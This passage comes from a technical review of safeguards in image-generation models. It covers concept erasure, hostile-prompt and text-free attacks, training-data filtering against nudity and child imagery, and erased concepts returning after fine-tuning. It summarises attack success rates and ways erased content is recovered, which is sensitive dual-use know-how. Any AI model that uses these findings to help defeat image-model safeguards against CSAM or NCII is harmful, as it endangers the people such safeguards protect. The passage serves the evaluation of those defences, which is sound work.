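UCE did better than ESD on the old model and much worse on the new ones. The last two rows differ only in the judge, and changing it lowered ESD's reduction from 78 to 47 percent. The 77 to 98 percent that Black Forest Labs reports for FLUX.2 is therefore hard to compare with any of these figures.

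Shared benchmarks can remove some of this confusion. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) compared unlearning methods on 33 concepts from six perspectives, and no method came first on all six. *eval-unlearn* (2026) runs methods on a common base model, scores them on nine measures and publishes a leaderboard with the settings behind each result.

### Hostile prompts, and the price of resisting them

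Chen and colleagues also used an automated tool that writes hostile prompts without access to the model's weights. AdvUnlearn removed 94 percent of the unsafe images that these prompts produced with the original model, MACE 85 percent, UCE 46 percent and ESD-u 24 percent. Most methods did better on hostile prompts than on ordinary ones. The test's design helps explain this, because each model had to suppress only one theme at a time and the tool didn't adapt its prompts to each erased model, as a determined attacker would.

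Attacks succeed far more often when they adapt to the model. When Zhang and colleagues searched for prompts that worked specifically against ESD, they succeeded 73 percent of the time. Adversarial training cut that rate to 43 percent, but adding the preservation loss needed to repair ordinary images raised it to 65 percent. The final AdvUnlearn design, which retrains the text encoder, lowered the rate to 21 percent, or 29 percent with a quicker search during training. However, its images matched harmless prompts less closely than the unmodified model's did.

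The protection was also weaker in other models and against other attacks. In two community models fitted with the AdvUnlearn encoder, the attack succeeded 43 and 61 percent of the time. An attacker who optimised the encoded input directly, without needing real words, succeeded 39 percent of the time against AdvUnlearn itself. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can supply such an input.

When Xiang and colleagues retested the adaptive prompt search in 2026, it succeeded much less often: 5.6 percent of the time against ESD and 0.7 percent against AdvUnlearn. They counted only recognisable explicit nudity, having found that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. On the unmodified model, the search succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent in Zhang and colleagues' test. AdvUnlearn still failed 49 percent of the time against an optimised input, but that figure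 is hard to interpret because the same kind of attack succeeded only 3.5 percent of the time on the unmodified model.

A later paper, *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), proposes a more efficient way to find the adversarial inputs used in training, using a single sample of the concept. But *AEGIS* (February 2026) still described erasing concepts robustly without harming the model's other abilities as a central, unsolved problem.

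### Removing a concept or cutting its link to words

A model that stops drawing churches on request might have lost the ability to draw them, or it might still be able to but no longer do so in response to the word "church". In both cases the user gets a coherent picture of something else, so the output for that prompt can't show which has happened. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that even an unmodified model returns a coherent picture for a string of random letters.

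Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, put the difference formally. Let $X$ be the set of prohibited pictures and $C$ the prompts that the developer had in mind. Suppression means that

$$P_\theta(x\in X\mid c)=0\quad\text{for every } c\in C$$

This says nothing about prompts outside $C$ or about slightly different weights. Removal in their sense would require

$$P_{\theta+\delta}(x\in X\mid c)=0\quad\text{for every prompt } c \text{ and every small change } \delta$$

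No finite test can prove that a model meets either condition, but a test can show that it fails the second. Liu and Zhang report that concepts erased with UCE and ESD often came back after light fine-tuning, and they conclude that both methods suppress concepts without removing them.

If an erased concept returns after fine-tuning on pictures of it, the model may have retained the concept or learned it afresh, because fine-tuning can also teach new subjects, as DreamBooth does. A fair control would be a model that was never trained on the concept, given the same fine-tuning. If the erased model recovered the concept much faster than the control learned it, the erased model probably still contained the concept.

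### Reaching the concept by another route

Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the erased weights alone and changing the model's inputs. They erased ten everyday objects and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, each separately, and used a classifier to check whether the concept appeared. In the table, a "partly finished picture" is one that the original model had begun and the erased model had to complete.

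| Method | Plain prompt | Optimised input | Partly finished picture | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All five methods look almost perfect on plain prompts. With an optimised input, the concept returned in most of the pictures from UCE but in hardly any from gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. STEREO, which alternates between searching for attacks and erasing the concept further, resisted optimised inputs but was weaker when given an unfinished picture to complete. The unmodified model scored 78 percent on that completion task.

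Gradient ascent and STEREO, the two most thorough methods, also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised those concepts in only about half of the pictures after either method, compared with three quarters after UCE. If a model uses the same drawing skills for many subjects, destroying its ability to draw one is bound to damage others. That would also explain why developers tend to prefer methods that leave more of the ability in place.

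Lu and colleagues also found that, as erasure grew stronger, models erased with gradient ascent tended to settle on one consistent substitute for the concept, while those erased with ESD produced a varied mixture. The single substitute would fit a model whose prompts still steer generation toward the concept but which can only produce its nearest neighbour, and the mixture would fit one whose prompts no longer steer generation toward the concept.

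Not all of these tests correspond to practical attacks, since someone who can start a picture with the original model doesn't need the erased one. But the result matters for image editing, where every request includes a picture. A safeguard that weakens the model's response to words may protect less when the picture supplies much of the content.

Xiang and colleagues found similar evidence for nudity. On ordinary prompts, most of the erased models they tested produced explicit images between 0 and 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent for the unmodified model. They then tested whether the models could render nudity without any text. The unmodified model did so in 42.4 percent of cases and the models erased with earlier methods in 39 to 47.5 percent, so by this measure those methods had little or no effect.

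The explanation for AdvUnlearn is that it retrains only the text encoder, so the original denoising network still draws the image when there is no text. STEREO and ESD do change the denoising network, but they still scored 47.5 and 39 percent, so changing that network isn't enough if the training concentrates on how it responds to words.

Text-free tests need careful controls. *TINA+* (2026), which introduced the version that Xiang and colleagues used, warns that a careless search can produce recognisable images of the target even from an untrained network with random weights. The newer version adds constraints to rule out such false positives. Even a valid result shows only that the network can still produce such images, and a user limited to text prompts may have no easy way to get them. That could be reassuring for a hosted service, but less so for open weights, where users control every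 input and can also change the network.

### Training the drawing itself

VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues' own method, tries to change what the network draws whether or not there is a prompt. Each training pair consists of a picture with the concept and an edited copy without it. For nudity, the edit adds clothing and leaves the rest of the picture alone. If $z$ is the latent of the original picture and $z'$ that of the clothed copy, the program adds noise to the original as usual:

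$$z_t=\alpha_t z+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

The factors $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the balance of picture and noise. Ordinary training would ask the network to estimate $\epsilon$. VisualErase asks for this instead:

$$\epsilon'=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z'}{\sigma_t}$$

Subtracting this "noise" from the mixture leaves the clothed picture. Suppose one number in the latent is 1 in the original and 0 in the clothed copy, with $\alpha_t=0.8$, $\sigma_t=0.6$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the target is 1.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.83. If the network estimates 1.83, subtracting 0.6 times that estimate removes all of the 1.1 and leaves 0, the clothed value.

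The network has to produce this output both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. In an experiment on Van Gogh's style, training with captions alone left the style recoverable without text in 66 percent of cases. Training with the empty prompt alone reduced that to 2 percent, and training with both reduced it to zero. Adding a preservation loss on the edited pictures then improved FID from 22.0 to 14.7.

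In tests for nudity, VisualErase produced no explicit images for ordinary prompts or in the text-free test. Under each of six other attacks, at most 0.1 percent of its images were explicit. FID rose from 14.0 to 15.5, and images matched harmless prompts as well as before. Some outputs showed the person clothed, and others had a blur over part of the body.

This is the best evidence so far that training can change more than the model's link between words and images, but it comes from one team and one old model. That team devised both the text-free test and the method that passes it, and the method trains the same path that the test uses. The nudity percentages are consistent with a test of 118 images. If that was the sample size, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2.5 percent. None of the seven attacks involved further training, so the results don't show whether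 the change would last.

The team also erased one celebrity's face. STEREO blocked every text-based attack, but it allowed 94 percent of the text-free attacks, compared with 6 percent for VisualErase. Erasing faces one by one could protect a few famous people, but anyone can be a victim of NCII, and the developer of an open model can't know in advance whose photograph a user will upload.

### Faster models can be less safe

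Many open models come in a fast version, distilled from a slower one so that it needs only a few denoising steps. *Haste Makes Waste?* compares these fast versions with the models they came from. The table gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged.

| Model | No erasure | After ESD | After EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 28 steps | 24.3% | 8.2% | 14.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 4 steps | 32.3% | 15.0% | 29.9% |
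| FLUX.1 [dev], 50 steps | 25.6% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Few-step version of FLUX.1 [dev], 4 steps | 32.8% | 8.4% | 16.3% |

Distillation raised the unsafe rate by about a third in one model family and over a quarter in the other. The researchers made the fast FLUX version themselves with a comparatively light form of distillation, and it still produced more nudity than the original. FLUX.1 [schnell], another fast model, scored slightly better than FLUX.1 [dev], but Black Forest Labs hasn't disclosed which model it came from, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation.

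Erasure also worked less well on the fast models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, EraseAnything barely changed the unsafe rate. On FLUX, applying erasure to the slow model before distilling it still left the fast model with a weaker reduction than the slow one.

This is partly because distillation for speed often builds classifier-free guidance into the weights, which distorts the direction that ESD subtracts. That direction is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the concept's name. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the direction for nudity had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the one in the slow model, where 1 would mean the same direction. The same small change to the weights also shifts the predictions of heavily distilled models two to four times as much.

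However, speed and safety don't seem to be in direct conflict. The researchers found that the weight changes for distillation and for erasure were almost unrelated, and they designed DICE, an erasure method for fast models. It erases along a straight path between noise and picture, and keeps the model close to its own earlier predictions. DICE cut the rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from 32.3 to 3.2 percent with a small loss of image quality. With a second judge, the share of images flagged fell less, from 66 to 43 percent. On the three fast models tested, hostile prompts succeeded between 12 and 50 percent of the time, depending on the model and the attack.

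These findings seem to conflict with the low rates that Black Forest Labs reports for its [klein] models, some of which are distilled for speed. Both can be true, because the company also gave its models safety training, and DICE shows that such training can more than reverse the effect of distillation. But the study makes distillation itself a less likely explanation for [klein]'s low rates. It didn't include any [klein] models, so it can't show whether the safety training, the filtered data or the models' smaller size made the difference.

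The number of steps also affects safety within a single model. Cutting FLUX.1 [dev] from 50 steps to 16 raised its unsafe rate from 25.6 to 28.1 percent, or from 8.2 to 10.0 percent with EraseAnything applied. Users who run a model themselves choose the number of steps and often lower it to save time, so a test at the recommended setting can understate how often they will get unsafe images.

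## How much does filtering the training data contribute?

Post-training usually leaves a model able to draw the things it has learned to avoid. Developers filter the training data in the hope that the model never learns to draw them. In the most thorough experiment so far, removing the unsafe images that a classifier could find cut the unsafe share of a model's output only from about 21 percent to 17 percent. The model could apparently still combine harmless things it had learned separately into unsafe pictures. Further training on entirely safe pictures then raised that share to 25 percent.

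### Why developers filter first

Developers have to filter the data before training, which is the most expensive part of a model's development. Gandikota and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. If the filter misses something, the developer must retrain the model or fall back on post-training. The advantage of filtering is that the developer doesn't have to predict how people will phrase their requests, because a model that really can't draw naked bodies won't draw them for any prompt.

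Removing known abuse images from the training data isn't enough to prevent a model from generating CSAM. Creţu and colleagues point out that the US definition has two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model trained on lawful photographs of children and lawful adult pornography may combine the two. Two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

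A developer can remove either ingredient from the training data. Removing all images of people would be more thorough, and Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers did this. They could not get it to draw any people, but few users would want such a model.

### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, kept images of children in its training data and filtered out sexual images. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users in November 2022 that an open model could not include both children and "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

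The filtered model still produced a good deal of nudity. Gandikota and colleagues ran the 4,703 I2P prompts through both versions, and a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Filtering may not account for all of this 48 percent reduction, because Stability AI also replaced the text encoder.

The filter also removed many harmless pictures. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had dramatically reduced the number of people in the training data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, the company trained the model further on less strictly filtered data and released it as version 2.1. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the new cut-off as 0.98 on the detector's scale, so the filter now removed only images rated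 almost certainly unsafe.

Mostaque also told critics that they could fine-tune the model on sexual content themselves, and that adding material to a model is much easier than removing it. One group was already planning a fundraising campaign for unrestricted models.

### How a model draws combinations it never saw

Image models are useful largely because they can draw combinations that are not in their training data. For example, a model can draw a purple lizard by combining what it has learned about purple with what it has learned about lizards. The same ability lets a model combine two lawful subjects into a prohibited picture.

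In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this with pictures of a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small. They trained models on some of the eight combinations and asked for the others. The models first learned the training examples, then combinations that differed from them in one respect, and then those that differed in two.

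To get a new combination right, a model has to get every part right at once. If its chances of getting shape, colour and size right are $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, its score for the whole picture is

$$p_1\times p_2\times p_3$$

If a model has a 50 percent chance of success at each of three separate skills, the product of those chances is 12.5 percent. At 90 percent each, the product is 73 percent. Steady progress on the separate skills can therefore make the ability to combine them appear quite suddenly. A safety test on an early checkpoint could miss an ability that emerges later in training, even if the training data stay the same.

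Okawa and colleagues also found that models needed considerably more training to combine concepts that were rare in the data. An imperfect filter therefore has some value, since making a concept rarer should make it harder for a model to learn to combine it with others. But with a long enough training run, the model might still learn to do so.

More recent work suggests that variety in the training data matters more than volume. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on coloured shapes, leaving out some of the colour and shape pairings. The models got about 40 percent of the missing pairings right when each shape appeared in only two colours on average, and all of them right when each appeared in six or more. Extra pictures of the same pairings gave no consistent benefit.

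The models were much worse at going beyond the range of their training data. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. They also failed to combine some skills. Even after training on three quarters of the possible pairings of shape and number, models drew the right shape in only 10 percent of the missing pairings, often because the objects touched and merged.

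These results favour removing a whole ingredient, such as nudity, over removing only the forbidden combination. A large photograph collection shows people of all ages in many settings and clothes, the kind of variety that helped Sethi and colleagues' models fill in missing pairings. If the collection contains no nudity, the model has to go outside the range of its training data to depict it. However, both studies used small models and geometric figures, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions directly to large generators.

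Some evidence suggests that models of real pictures have a similar structure. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) compared the internal activity of two such models across prompts about animals, styles, actions and foods. Prompts from the same category produced much more similar activity than prompts from different categories. A model that represents animals separately from actions should be better able to show an animal doing something that the model has never seen that animal do.

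### Changing only the training data

Companies rarely publish their training data, and their models differ in many other ways, so outsiders can't tell how much effect filtering had. Friedrich and colleagues avoided these problems by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven collections of images, many of which came from other generators, including FLUX and Midjourney. The LlavaGuard classifier flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images, or 1.2 percent, as unsafe. The researchers removed these images from one model's training data and added duplicates of them to the data for others, then judged 10,000 images generated by each model.

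The table shows the four models with roughly 8 million training images each.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Safe prompts only | Adversarial prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (as collected) | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering made no measurable difference with safe prompts. With adversarial prompts, training on filtered data led to about a fifth less unsafe output than training on the data as collected, and over a third less than training on the most contaminated set.

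Most of the harm came from the first few unsafe images per hundred. Friedrich and colleagues summarised the pattern with a curve, in which $p$ is the unsafe percentage of the training data and $q$ the unsafe percentage of the output:

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

At $p=1.2$ the fraction is one half, so the data as collected already had half of the maximum effect. Halving the contamination from 9.6 to 4.8 percent lowers $q$ by only about one point, whereas removing the last 1.2 percent lowers it by about five points on the curve and by four in the measurements. A developer therefore gains little from partly cleaning a very contaminated collection.

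The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the researchers put 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million, making it 9.6 percent unsafe, the model's unsafe rate was 26.2 percent. When they spread the same images through a collection of 8 million, the rate was 20.6 percent. With the share held at 1.2 percent, collections of 1 million and 8 million gave similar results. Training for twice as long on data that were 0.6 percent unsafe barely changed the rate, even though the model saw each unsafe image twice as many times.

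Chance affected the results, especially for the models trained on filtered data. Friedrich and colleagues retrained two of the models from different random starting points, making five versions of each. The versions trained on filtered data averaged 17.7 percent unsafe output, compared with 21.8 percent for those trained on unfiltered data. Filtering therefore still reduced unsafe output by about four percentage points on average, but individual filtered models ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 percent.

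Filtering helped more with nudity than with most other categories. Removing the 1.2 percent of images that were unsafe cut the share of outputs judged to show nudity from 4.5 to 2.7 percent, a 40 percent reduction, and the share judged sexual from 3.2 to 2.4 percent. Weapons were the most common category of unsafe training images, but removing them made little difference. Rates for hate and self-harm showed no clear link to contamination. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, while humiliation depends on the context of a scene. The overall figure of four points therefore understates the benefit for a developer worried about NCII.

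Unlike Stable Diffusion 2's filter, this one did not noticeably reduce image quality. FID was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without it, and two other quality scores were also nearly the same. But the filter removed only one image in 80, and average scores can stay nearly the same even when images of particular subjects get worse.

Black Forest Labs, which filters its own training data, employs the first author and supplied some of the computing resources. The findings aren't especially favorable to filtering, since the filtered model still produced unsafe images for almost a fifth of adversarial prompts. The researchers have released the models, images and labels for others to check.

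### What filtering left behind

LlavaGuard may have missed many unsafe training images, which could explain the remaining unsafe rate of 16.6 percent. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection using only images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7 percent of the images, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6 percent. Retraining alone could move the rate by several points, so even this small drop may not be due to the stricter filtering.

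To test whether the synthetic training images caused the problem, the researchers trained a model on about 1.5 million real web pictures, again removing everything that LlavaGuard flagged. That model's unsafe rate was higher, at 23.1 percent.

Changing the text encoder had more effect. The original model used T5-Gemma, a general-purpose encoder. This table compares T5-Gemma with ordinary CLIP and with Safe-CLIP, the safety-trained version of CLIP.

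| Text encoder | Data as collected | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Ordinary CLIP is the fairest baseline for Safe-CLIP because they share a design. Filtering alone cut CLIP's rate by 21 percent, safety training of the encoder alone cut it by 30 percent, and both measures together cut it by 48 percent. If the measures worked independently, the combined reduction would be about 44 percent, so neither seems to make the other redundant. The developer has to choose the encoder before the main training, because the rest of the model learns to work with it.

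The encoder doesn't explain all the unsafe output that remained. Friedrich and colleagues identified the direction in which T5-Gemma's vectors for unsafe prompts differed from those for safe ones, but removing it during generation did not lower the unsafe rate. They conclude, by elimination, that the denoising network can combine individually safe parts into unsafe pictures. They did not trace any particular output back to the training images that made it possible, but their conclusion fits the experiments with shapes, and nobody has found a better explanation in these data.

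The remaining failures were also unpredictable. The researchers used a filtered model to generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. About 57 percent of the prompts never gave an unsafe picture, 2 percent always did, and the rest sometimes did. Blocking known bad prompts would therefore not remove the problem, and someone with the weights can keep trying new starting noise.

Fine-tuning then took away much of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues trained all the models further on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe. The filtered model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. The rate for the model trained on unfiltered data rose by 6.0 points to 26.6 percent, so filtering's advantage shrank from four points to just over one. Safe-CLIP didn't prevent a similar rise, although the model that used it remained safer than the one with T5-Gemma.

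The fine-tuning pictures can't have taught the models unsafe content directly. Friedrich and colleagues think the pictures made the models more capable and their output more realistic in general, so the models produced unsafe pictures successfully more often. If that is right, some of a newly trained model's safety comes from its limited ability to generate images.

The same process may help explain why newer open models produce more unsafe images. In the researchers' comparison of 17 models, nudity stayed flat over time while hate and self-harm rose steeply. Developers may have filtered sexual images more carefully than other material. The trend doesn't prove that developers became careless, because better models follow all kinds of prompts more closely, and a company may be targeting only illegal content while the classifiers cover much more.

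### Removing children from the training data

Creţu and colleagues tested the other option Mostaque had described, removing images of children from the training data. They preferred it because "person under 18" is easier to define, and so to filter, than "sexually explicit conduct". Since they could not lawfully generate CSAM, they measured how easily the resulting models could draw a child wearing glasses.

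The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in a dataset, using the picture, the caption or both. The best found 93.9 percent of the child images in a sample from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, but it also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures that showed people but no children. On LAION-Face, a larger collection of images with human faces, the same method found 87 percent. A more accurate combination would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to process the whole collection one picture at a time.

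The chosen filter removed more than a quarter of each dataset but still missed many images of children. The researchers estimate that at least 9,800 remained in CC3M, which originally had 2.3 million images, and about 519,000 in LAION-Face, which had 34 million. In the billions of images that companies use, even a 94 percent detection rate would leave millions of images of children.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections and had people judge the pictures. The table gives $Q$, the number of tries needed for a 95 percent chance of success, and the average age raters estimated for the children in successful pictures. The first figure in each pair is for CC3M and the second for LAION-Face.

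| Model and approach | $Q$ | Average apparent age |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, researchers' prompts | Baseline | 7.6 / 7.4 |
| Filtered, researchers' prompts | 12 / 9 | 15.0 / 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated prompt search | 9 / 7 | 14.6 / 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | One more than baseline / same as baseline | 11.3 / 9.9 |

A $Q$ of 12 means that about 23 percent of the pictures succeeded, and a $Q$ of 9 means about 30 percent did. Both rates are far too high for a safeguard to allow. Filtering did make the children look much older, but further training on ordinary pictures of children removed most of that difference and nearly all the extra tries.

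The recovery seems slightly less complete when measured by the raters' confidence. On a seven-point scale, filtering lowered their confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses by 2.4 points for CC3M and 2.1 for LAION-Face. After fine-tuning, confidence was still 0.9 points (CC3M) and 0.4 points (LAION-Face) lower than for the unfiltered models. An attacker needed about as many tries as with the unfiltered models, but many of the pictures that counted as successes were less convincing.

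The team also personalised the models to draw particular children. Filtering made no statistically significant difference to whether raters saw a child wearing glasses or recognised the child. The test involved only three children, ten pictures of each from every model, and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a moderate effect. A large effect seems unlikely, though, because personalisation gives the model what the filter removed.

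Filtering also changed harmless pictures. Besides the changes to playgrounds and mothers, the LAION-Face model drew "woman" more often as a painting or in another artificial style. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed this and kept the mothers from looking older. On CC3M, however, the same filter made the model worse at drawing playgrounds and made its pictures of mothers more stylised.

### Does filtering really give open models "no protection"?

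Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of removing children from the training data protect closed models only a little and open models not at all. However, an open model used exactly as downloaded gets the same limited protection as a closed one. Filtering somewhat lowers users' success rate and makes the generated children look older. For people who change the weights, the evidence supports something close to "no protection".

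One objection is that the models were trained on far fewer images than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well at larger scale, because more child images would slip through, and they cite the lower $Q$ on LAION-Face as support. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because by their estimates about 2 percent of the filtered LAION-Face images still showed children, compared with about 0.6 percent of the filtered CC3M images. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, the share of unwanted images mattered more than the number. A company with a larger collection and an equally good detector might therefore do no worse than Creţu and colleagues did, though fine-tuning would still be a problem.

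The use of glasses as a proxy is a more serious limitation. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and web pictures show them on all sorts of people, so they should be easy to transfer. Sexual conduct involves the whole body and often more than one person. Sethi and colleagues found that some pairs of skills combined almost perfectly and others hardly at all, so success with glasses can't establish how readily a filtered model would produce abuse images. The figure of 12 tries should not be used as an estimate for CSAM. The fine-tuning result depends less on the proxy, because fine-tuning restored the ability to draw children, which any such image requires.

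$Q$ counted any picture that raters thought showed someone under 18, and the average apparent age after filtering was about 15. Age is hard to judge near that boundary, particularly in imperfect generated pictures. If the test had counted only young children, producing a match with the filtered models would have taken many more tries. So filtering probably gave younger children more protection than $Q$ indicates, as long as nobody changed the weights. After fine-tuning, the average apparent age was only about two and a half to four years above the unfiltered models'.

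A better detector would not solve this, because users can fine-tune a model to add a concept that was completely absent from its training data. To imitate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that appeared after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. No prompt they tried made the model draw it. After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, 87 out of 100 outputs showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, so the model could combine the new concept with one it had already learned, as in ordinary personalisation. More complex subjects may take more effort, because Sprigatito is a simple, catlike cartoon and the model could already draw cats and cartoons.

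None of this directly measures how filtering affects FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs says it removes nude and pornographic images, the opposite of what Creţu and colleagues tested. It then adds several rounds of safety training, and neither study tested filtering followed by this kind of post-training. The Safe-CLIP results suggest that safeguards at two different stages can add to each other, at least until someone trains the model further.

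## Do the gains survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Ordinary fine-tuning usually removes part of a safety reduction, and sometimes nearly all of it, even when every training picture is harmless. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one method's reduction in nudity fell from 95 percent to 17 percent after a short round of fine-tuning. Another method's reduction fell much less, from 88 percent to 68 percent. People who do this kind of fine-tuning aren't trying to weaken a safeguard, and they may not notice that they have, because their pictures often improve. Researchers have tested FLUX models much less, and no published test appears to cover FLUX.2.

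### How much of the reduction is left

In 2025, Li and colleagues introduced ResAlign, a method meant to make safety training last, and also measured how well existing methods last. They fine-tuned several safety-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on a small set of harmless images, and compared each model's outputs before and after. They tested the models on the 931 prompts in I2P's sexual category and used NudeNet to check the outputs for nudity.

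One collection came from DreamBench++ and showed people and artistic styles. Its publisher certifies that it contains no harmful images. The other came from DiffusionDB, a set of pictures that Stable Diffusion users made on public Discord channels.

The unmodified model produced nudity in 36.0 percent of images. The table gives the rate for each safety-trained model and, in brackets, the reduction from 36.0 percent, calculated from the published rates.

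| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% (95%) | 10.4% (71%) | 29.8% (17%) |
| RACE | 3.1% (91%) | 12.7% (65%) | 21.7% (40%) |
| RECE | 4.3% (88%) | 7.4% (79%) | 11.6% (68%) |
| Receler | 6.3% (82%) | 14.2% (61%) | 18.3% (49%) |
| ESD | 6.8% (81%) | 16.6% (54%) | 22.1% (39%) |
| SafeGen | 12.0% (67%) | 31.5% (12%) | 33.4% (7%) |

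Every method lost ground on both collections. To compare methods that started at different levels, one can work out how much of each method's own reduction was left. If $r_0$ is the unmodified model's rate, the share retained is

$$\frac{r_0-r_{\text{after}}}{r_0-r_{\text{before}}}$$

On DiffusionDB, AdvUnlearn retained (36.0 − 29.8) ÷ (36.0 − 1.8), or 18 percent, of its reduction in violative outputs after fine-tuning. ESD retained 48 percent and RECE 77 percent. AdvUnlearn's $Q$, the number of images needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one violative output, fell from 163 to 9, compared with 7 for the unmodified model.

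AdvUnlearn was the safest model before fine-tuning but among the least safe afterwards. Training it against hostile prompts didn't protect it against changes to its weights. A developer choosing between AdvUnlearn and RECE from the first column would pick the one less suited to fine-tuning.

A second set of prompts, scored with a different classifier, gave similar results. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, AdvUnlearn's reduction on that test fell from 98 to 33 percent, and ESD's fell from 95 to 56 percent. The reductions shrank on both tests, but by different amounts.

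Fine-tuning can make a model less safe whether or not it has had safety training, as it did in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, but a control by Li and colleagues suggests that most of the rise came from the safety training wearing off. They personalised the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 in four ways, using pictures of a dog, paintings, Pokémon characters and faces, and its rate stayed between 32 and 36 percent. The control is imperfect because these weren't the collections in the table.

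Two details of the test may exaggerate the worst figures. AdvUnlearn's safeguard is in the text encoder, which the researchers retrained along with the denoising network to measure the worst case. Many users would leave the encoder alone. DiffusionDB also has no certificate like the one for DreamBench++, so a few suggestive pictures could have contributed to the larger losses on it.

### Erased people and objects come back too

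Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) had already described the problem in *Unstable Unlearning* and named it concept resurgence. They used seven methods to erase celebrities, objects, a film character and several kinds of unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each model on other examples of the same general kind. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities from a model, they fine-tuned it on pictures of ten different ones.

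The table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after fine-tuning. EraseDiff, like ESD, erases by training the model further.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Hate, self-harm, violence and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 65% → 67% |

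The celebrity results are the clearest evidence that these models still contained what they had stopped generating. A classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 95 percent of the portraits that the ESD model generated after fine-tuning. None of those celebrities appeared in the fine-tuning images, so the models can't have learned the faces from those images.

Fine-tuning barely changed UCE's results, but UCE had removed little unsafe content to begin with. The researchers chose prompts that had previously given inappropriate images at least 70 percent of the time, and with UCE the model still gave unsafe images 65 percent of the time. They also judged the images with Q16, a classifier that Alam and colleagues later dropped as unreliable. UCE's results for celebrities and objects are more impressive, since it removed almost everything there and fine-tuning didn't bring it back.

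The newer Stable Diffusion 2.1 was no more robust. ESD suppressed unsafe content better on that model, cutting it to 16 percent, but fine-tuning brought it back to 78 percent.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that an erased object sometimes appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in a picture of an airplane. This happened in under 1 percent of prompts on average for every method, but if it also occurs with nudity, users could get prohibited images without asking for them.

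### What the SPQR score measures

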